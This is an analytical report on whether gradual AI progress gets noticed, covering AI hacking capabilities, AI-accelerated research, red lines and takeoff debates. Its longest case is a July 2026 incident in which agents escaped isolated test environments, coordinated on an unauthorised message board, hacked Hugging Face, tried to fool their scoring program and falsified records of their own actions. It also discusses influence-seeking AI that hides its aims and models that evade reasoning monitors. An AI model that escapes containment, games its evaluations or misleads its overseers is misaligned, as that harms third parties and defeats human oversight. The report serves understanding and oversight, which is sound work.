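Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's skill in security as "a direct result" of its general ability to write software and act as an agent. A model that understands complicated programs well enough to change them can also find their weaknesses. The boiling-frog argument depends on this sort of side effect, where improving a useful skill also produces a dangerous one. Anthropic's account also suggests that any company working on better programming assistants will end up with a similar model, whether or not it intends to. Google,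 by contrast, trained Gemini 4 Argon specifically to defend against hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

It is less clear how suddenly the skill arrived. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in many of the model's scores. The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and said that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. Much of the progress since then had therefore come through models that anyone could use. The last of Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview. According to a commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the hacking tests in its own system card, so those tests could not show how much more it could do. Anthropic made a clear decision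 about Mythos Preview, but it released the earlier models in the normal way.

The restricted model then improved without changing its name. In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it broke into one network in 6 of 10 attempts and into the other in 3 of 10. No model had succeeded on the second network before. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, within about a month an outside evaluator caught an incremental upgrade to a model that few people could use. Ordinary services rarely get that kind of attention between major releases.

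### How long the restriction mattered

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up. It warned, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ordinary ChatGPT users 16 days later. In the UK tests in May, the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5, but those tests do not show how GPT-5.5 compared with the version Anthropic had announced in April. By June Anthropic was preparing a wider release, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic prepares broader Claude Mythos release after Project Glasswing security push*.

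By October several companies' models had nearly equal scores on a test of repairing security flaws. Hindustan Times reported 68% for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, and 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Repairing a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, but Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview implies that the two improve together. Google released Argon first to selected security specialists, without the usual restrictions on hacking, and then to the public later the same month. The US government had access before release under a voluntary process.

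The Chinese developer Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. The rest may have come from general progress in programming, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's improvement did, or from related material that Moonshot left in.

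Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights public on November 4, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models' results come from different tests, so they don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. But users can now fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro, perhaps on the material that Moonshot removed. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the new result is also a very large change for one version number.

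The label "noticed and acted on" fits Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed the model's hacking ability before release, and a government institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had found. The label is too generous for hacking ability in general. Each company noticed the danger and took some precaution, ranging from withholding a model to filtering its training data, but together these precautions did not keep the ability restricted for long. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July even though the company had noticed the danger. Anthropic's delay still helped, because defenders were able to repair flaws before many attackers had comparable tools.

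### Google's evidence on AI research

AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly because, if models do more of the work of improving their successors, every other capability may arrive faster and people may understand the process less well. The extreme case, in which AI improves itself with little or no human help, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole, although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. According to the technology site iXBT's summary of the evidence, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's contribution, and people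 checked every change before release. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff. The company rated the risk from AI-driven acceleration as low for now.

Google's leaders described the same work differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said that month that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told the Big Technology podcast that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" (Big Technology, *Far from RSI?*). At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited it for the faster pace of development (Mint, 2026, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*).

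Google's October report had given another explanation for Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high scores: greater investment and more computing power. Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks later, after Google had released more models, so things may have changed by then. He also spoke as the head of a company competing with other AI developers, and the published accounts of the interview contain no measurements.

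The numbers in the report are consistent with both views. DeepMind tracks its models with an index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward, about 30% faster. DeepMind found that the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it, but the company could not rule out a real increase in pace. It treated this result as reassuring, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had treated similar uncertainty about biological weapons as a reason for stronger safeguards.

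### Other companies and forecasters

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. The rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to its research.

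OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These figures measure how much researchers value the agents, not how much the agents speed up research.

METR's examination of Anthropic, described earlier, found a larger change than Google did, with models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. In November the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, made its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest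 gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If that estimate is right, Google's finding may mean only that Google was behind or that its measurements were not sensitive enough. There is much less reason to accept the new forecast if the estimate is wrong. Either way, forecasters have noticed the trend before it reached the level they are worried about, contrary to the boiling-frog argument.

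### Why the date of automation is hard to fix

Suppose that a safety framework required a review once AI research was half automated. Google's figures would give at least three answers:

| Measure at Google DeepMind | Figure | Above one half? |
|---|---|---|
| Production code that AI writes | More than 75% | Yes |
| Tasks that Argon solves in an internal test | About half | Borderline |
| Code changes that agents complete alone | 11.9% | No |

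The last figure was 7.5% in April and 11.9% in September. It will reach 50% in the spring of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two data points cannot show which is more likely, so the date is uncertain by more than two years even for this one measure.

The share of code that AI writes is particularly hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai called the company's 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches. The share also leaves out human effort, since a person may spend an hour deciding what a program should do and a minute checking what the AI wrote.

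A high degree of automation can also coexist with a small effect on speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If writing code is 30% of the work and AI does it ten times as fast, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by that much, research becomes 5.3 times as fast, and at 100% it becomes 10 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last parts of the job, so a company could automate tasks for years and see little effect before research sped up sharply. In practice, people would move to the tasks where they were still needed, which would make the change less abrupt.

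Google tries to deal with this by setting separate thresholds for acceleration and automation, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains. But measuring acceleration requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, during a period when companies were also hiring people and buying more chips. The comparison in DeepMind's report begins too late to provide that estimate, because DeepMind's researchers were already using AI before April 2026.

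Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on most of the company's automated tests of autonomy that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the next level of danger. The company therefore asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to a commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, 11 said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then questioned the five again but not the 11.

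The commenter objected to going back only to those who said yes, and simple arithmetic supports the objection. If one answer in five would change on further questioning, a second round with everyone would on average turn one yes into a no and about two noes into yeses. Questioning only those who said yes can only reduce the number of yeses. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the one about the previous model covered only heavy users of AI. These problems don't show that the answer was wrong, but they do show how much a threshold can depend on the choice of people and questions once the tests have stopped working.

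Experts who agree on the facts may still disagree about what those facts mean. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who see AI's growing part in research as a step towards full automation, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Pichai and the researchers who expect recursive self-improvement within a year may disagree less than they seem to, because Pichai was talking about the end of the process, while most of the researchers, interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI, were talking about when it would begin.

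In AI research, dangerous capabilities were therefore noticed but disputed. The companies are watching them closely and have published a good deal of evidence. Politicians have noticed too, and in September Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. But Google did not conclude that the acceleration required a new decision, and the disagreement about definitions makes such a decision easy to postpone.

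### Red lines

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam* argues that dangerous capabilities in general don't prompt the response that people who proposed red lines expected. They expected that a capability would appear, everyone would notice, and something would change. Instead, according to the essay, the capability appears, companies deploy it, and people then argue about whether it counts as crossing the line.

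Its best example is internet access. Some early proposals said AI should not be allowed to act independently online. Companies now sell agents that do this, and the discussion has moved on to permissions and monitoring. Companies advertised the change, so it did not go unnoticed. It is closer to a limit that people abandoned than to one they crossed by accident, so it better supports the claim that small steps win acceptance than the claim that they escape attention.

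The essay's other examples are less convincing. It treats self-copying as an ability AI systems gained long ago, and cites the autonomy tests that Opus 4.6 saturated. But a test that no longer rules out an ability does not prove that the model has it. The essay also concedes that no public measurement shows when AI began to give novices significant help with biological weapons, and that this may not have happened yet.

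Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post about red lines the essay discusses, replied that failure so far is no reason to stop drawing them. He thinks of a red line as a rule for developers, such as a limit on computing power or a required test, rather than an event that sets off an alarm. Such a rule avoids many of the disputes, because it is easier to check whether a company ran a test than whether its model could help a terrorist.

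The essay's author replied that unenforced lines do harm, because each one that companies cross without consequences makes the next easier to ignore. He feared that even a chemical attack carried out with AI's help might seem like just another line crossed. Another commenter thought that steady progress would probably never produce a clear line, and that people should prepare for a *warning shot*, an incident serious enough to show a danger but limited enough to allow a response.

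The three cases only partly fit the essay's account. Anthropic acted on Opus 4 and Mythos Preview because of its own rules or tests, before any public argument about definitions. In AI research, where nobody agrees on the measure, the account fits quite well.

### Monitoring across models

Most of this evidence comes from developers that chose to publish it, and each used its own tests. Tracking how far a capability has spread requires running the same tests repeatedly on many companies' models over time.

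Concordia AI, which helped write the framework for open-weight models described earlier, began doing this in 2025. Its monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers in China, the United States and elsewhere, and tracks risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform combines tests of what models can do with tests of how safely they behave. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk score any model had reached rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7.

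Such records show cumulative change even if every developer compares its latest model only with the last one. They also show where safeguards are weak. Only 40% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but behaved about as safely.

The risk scores mix ability with behaviour. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores in the same year that both companies said they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. A model that refuses dangerous requests gets a low score, but someone who gets around the refusals or switches off the filters can still use its abilities. Someone who tracks only the combined score could miss a steady rise in ability if better refusals offset it.

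The platform has no power over the companies it covers. It could have recorded the jump from 33% to 81% between two Kimi models, but Moonshot would still have decided whether to publish the weights.

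## Whether gradual progress makes oversight easier or harder

People noticed AI's growing abilities in biology, hacking and AI research partly because those abilities grew over several models. Many researchers and companies think gradual progress makes AI safer because each system gives people a chance to prepare for the next. According to the boiling-frog argument, gradual progress makes AI less safe because people overlook small changes. Which view is right depends on how much time people have between steps, whether early failures resemble later ones, and whether institutions act on what they learn.

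### Gradual and sudden takeoff

The best-known definition of a gradual takeoff comes from *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He predicted that the world economy would double in size over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If the economy grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the number of years it takes to double is

$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

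At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a sudden takeoff, the world would go from ordinary growth to far more extreme growth without a four-year doubling in between.

Christiano called his prediction a slow takeoff, but growth of 19% a year would be much faster than anything the world economy has experienced. He expected the process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily fail to respond unless they prepared in advance. Unlike believers in a sudden takeoff, he thought weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

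In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system nearly always precedes a powerful one, but denied that the weaker system must have nearly as much effect. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect people to catch it, while an AI that could hide everything might act. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

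Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Humans have far more effect on the world than chimpanzees, although their brains are similar. Christiano argued that this happened because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology. AI developers deliberately make their systems more useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design had evidently produced a huge range of new abilities at once, and that this could happen again whatever developers aimed for.

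Yudkowsky's picture is more worrying for oversight than Christiano's, because governments could watch a long series of upgrades and see nothing out of the ordinary until the last one. In Christiano's picture, they would see from the economy that something extraordinary was happening.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI bases its release policy on the view that gradual progress makes oversight easier. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, gives citizens and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. It added that people could also decide what they wanted while the stakes were relatively low. The company therefore favours *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models to the public so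 that developers and society learn from each one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the right approach to deployment depends on whether progress is sudden or continuous. If AGI will arrive in one jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Even then, OpenAI said it might restrict a very risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools and discoveries that the model produced.

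Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to this history. He had worked on GPT-2 and pointed out that OpenAI had already deployed it iteratively, releasing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one. He also thought the new account shifted the burden of proof. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported his fear that OpenAI would release models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

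The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejected the policy altogether. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that, because trial and error works only when people survive the errors.

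Brundage's objection applies more directly to incremental upgrades. Continuous progress is a good reason to expect developers to learn from each release, but it doesn't determine how much they need to learn before the next one. If a developer releases each model because the last one went well, it has no clear point at which to stop.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to expect that people will have time. They argue that turning AI methods into products is slower than improving the methods, and that organisations are even slower to change how they operate. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

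Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could kill people. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can insist on better evidence.

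The argument from slow adoption is strong for a hospital considering its first AI system, but weaker for an incremental upgrade. Once an organisation has adopted a service, trained its staff and connected its records, a more capable version can arrive overnight. Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants help with an attack doesn't have to go through a hospital's approval process.

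### The missing fire alarm

Time is of little use if nobody feels able to act. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three real participants sat together, somebody responded in only three of eight groups. If they had decided independently, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups ($1 - 0.25^3$). Participants apparently took each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

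A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that the signs of approaching AGI would always be open to argument, like smoke, and that no event would make it socially safe to react.

He did not expect experts to provide the alarm either. In a survey he cited, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. Others, asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, gave even odds within 44 years. Katja Grace, who led the survey, later disputed the need for a single alarm, arguing that people often come to act together on a danger as evidence and discussion accumulate.

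Capability thresholds are partly an attempt to create an alarm for dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, the evidence was debatable, but the company's rules gave its staff a reason to act anyway. Fear of looking foolish is also probably a smaller obstacle to acting than it was in 2017, now that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But one company's thresholds only prompt action from people who have agreed to follow them.

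### Decline without a dangerous capability

Christiano did not think a gradual takeoff would necessarily end well. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described two ways it could go wrong. In the first, AI becomes much better at achieving goals people can measure than goals they actually care about. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems take over more decisions, human judgement has less influence on what happens.

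In the other scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as that helps them. People notice and correct the clumsy ones, which leaves those that are better at hiding their aims. Eventually a war or some other shock causes many systems to fail at once, by which time people depend on them too heavily to recover. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that people would struggle to take work back from AI if nothing else could do it nearly as efficiently.

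Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further by describing how people could lose influence without any AI system scheming. Its main addition to Christiano's account is that changes in the economy, culture or the state can each weaken people's influence in the other two. For instance, companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, while AI-written media makes those laws seem reasonable. People usually rely on one of these institutions to correct another, which becomes harder if all three are moving in the same direction.

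Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk, in which social harms interact as they build up. Researchers who studied these harms one at a time would therefore underestimate the total.

The boiling-frog argument depends on a dangerous capability, but *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis do not, so better review triggers would do little to catch the dangers they describe. Detecting those dangers would require measuring changes in society instead, such as how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's wages. All three accounts hold that no particular moment forces a decision.

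### What the disagreement turns on

How much time people have depends on their own speed as well as AI's. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every $D$ days and an institution takes $L$ days to respond to a warning. By the time it responds, ability has grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 129 days, which means it grows by a factor of 1.9 in four months, 7 in one year and 50 in two. Task length doesn't measure danger, and the trend may not continue. But even a legislature that responds quickly by its own standards could still be several model generations late.

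Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this calculation should instead measure how quickly people put new abilities to consequential use. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, and that professionals in supposedly cautious fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The group also expects AI to transform AI research first, and slow adoption elsewhere would not delay this because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory immediately.

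Narayanan discussed the same question with Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Narayanan thought AI agents would have to learn many tasks through real-world use, where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this would limit their progress. Cotra was more concerned that companies might advance rapidly in secret. She wanted them to reveal more about their best internal systems so that outsiders would have some warning, and Narayanan also favoured greater transparency.

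Early failures are useful practice only if later ones are similar. OpenAI assumes in its policy that they often will be, but concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano both described cases like Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which later failures would not resemble earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on learning from early failures because they think people can limit what an AI system can do whether or not its aims are good.

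Yudkowsky was also sceptical about institutions. Christiano had imagined that people would be alarmed by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, but Yudkowsky thought they might still leave the important measures undone. In the 2021 discussion, he pointed out that rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories for the rest of the world, even after Covid had shown the danger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

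An incident in July 2026 is the best test so far of how institutions respond. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, in computer environments it meant to keep isolated. Agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

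Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

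Most of the attackers were looking for information about the scoring program so that they could fool it. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. They were trying to deceive the scoring program, but the same methods could mislead a person reading the records.

The agents had given signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most of them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alert of June 27:

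| Date | Sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its importance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
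| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded a shared service and it failed | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in to its own agents |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

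Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign and the decision to stop. Staff dealt with each problem and carried on, which seems to fit the boiling-frog argument. But OpenAI blames poor communication as well as poor judgement, and a company can correct poor communication. The outside investigators could not determine how much each contributed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit.

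The failure was of a familiar kind. Researchers have known for a decade about *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developer did not intend. In OpenAI's own example, a boat-racing program kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI also found that more complicated cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. These early failures resembled the later one, but OpenAI measured the increase only after the break-in.

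The scale still surprised people who study such failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their exercises. Six months earlier, most publicly known cases had involved a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. Cotra called the break-in a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one because future agents might hide their actions better.

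A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a less alarming explanation, that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. If the commenter is right, a developer could prevent much of the trouble by removing impossible exercises and rewarding agents that stop and report them. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own exercises to gather information for other agents, which is hard to explain as effort on an assigned task.

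The break-in is only a partial test of iterative deployment, because the public never used the main model. OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on its products and left some of them off its internal tests. It later found that, in the same exercises, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. Learning from customers would therefore not have revealed the problem. As models become more capable, a developer needs to learn from internal testing before it releases them to the public.

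### The official response

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training for two weeks. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also required automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The company says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had covered the July tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

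Some of this caution had a separate cause. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company might have slowed down that month even if its agents had never reached Hugging Face.

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI requesting more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and misled the public about safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up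 profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack a "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture and one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the complaint is right, however, the public never saw most of the smaller warnings it would have needed to learn from gradual progress.

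California also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC's questions included safety incidents and safeguards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission, which can restrict the sale of a model, plans to investigate both companies as soon as December. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that EU law exempts this kind of testing as research, The Next Web reported in October.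 If they are right, the Commission's powers would begin only after testing, the stage at which the break-ins happened.

### What changed for later upgrades

OpenAI's monitoring rule improves on the review triggers described earlier because it does not depend on the size of an upgrade. It covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, however small the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This stricter approach is probably part of why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

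The new rules slowed OpenAI's upgrades but did not stop them. OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the August warning about Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also let dots use more apps, passwords and payment methods that autumn. The new controls mainly concern how OpenAI trains and tests models, so they do not directly limit the access it gives agents in its products.

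The complaint describes one incident that tested the new controls. On September 20, an agent allegedly escaped from its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI was much faster to notice a problem than it had been in the spring, but it took longer to stop the run than its rule for severe alerts allows. It is unclear whether that rule applied to this alert.

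Monitoring may also become less effective. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

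Pachocki expects developers to slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards, and wants governments to make those standards mandatory. OpenAI has said it will work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. But Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, so each company has a reason to keep going until the others agree.

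By early December 2026, none of the official actions had required OpenAI to get approval for its next upgrade. California's suit was less than three weeks old, the FTC was still gathering evidence, and the European investigations had not begun. If METR's trend held, the length of task that AI can complete would have roughly doubled since July.
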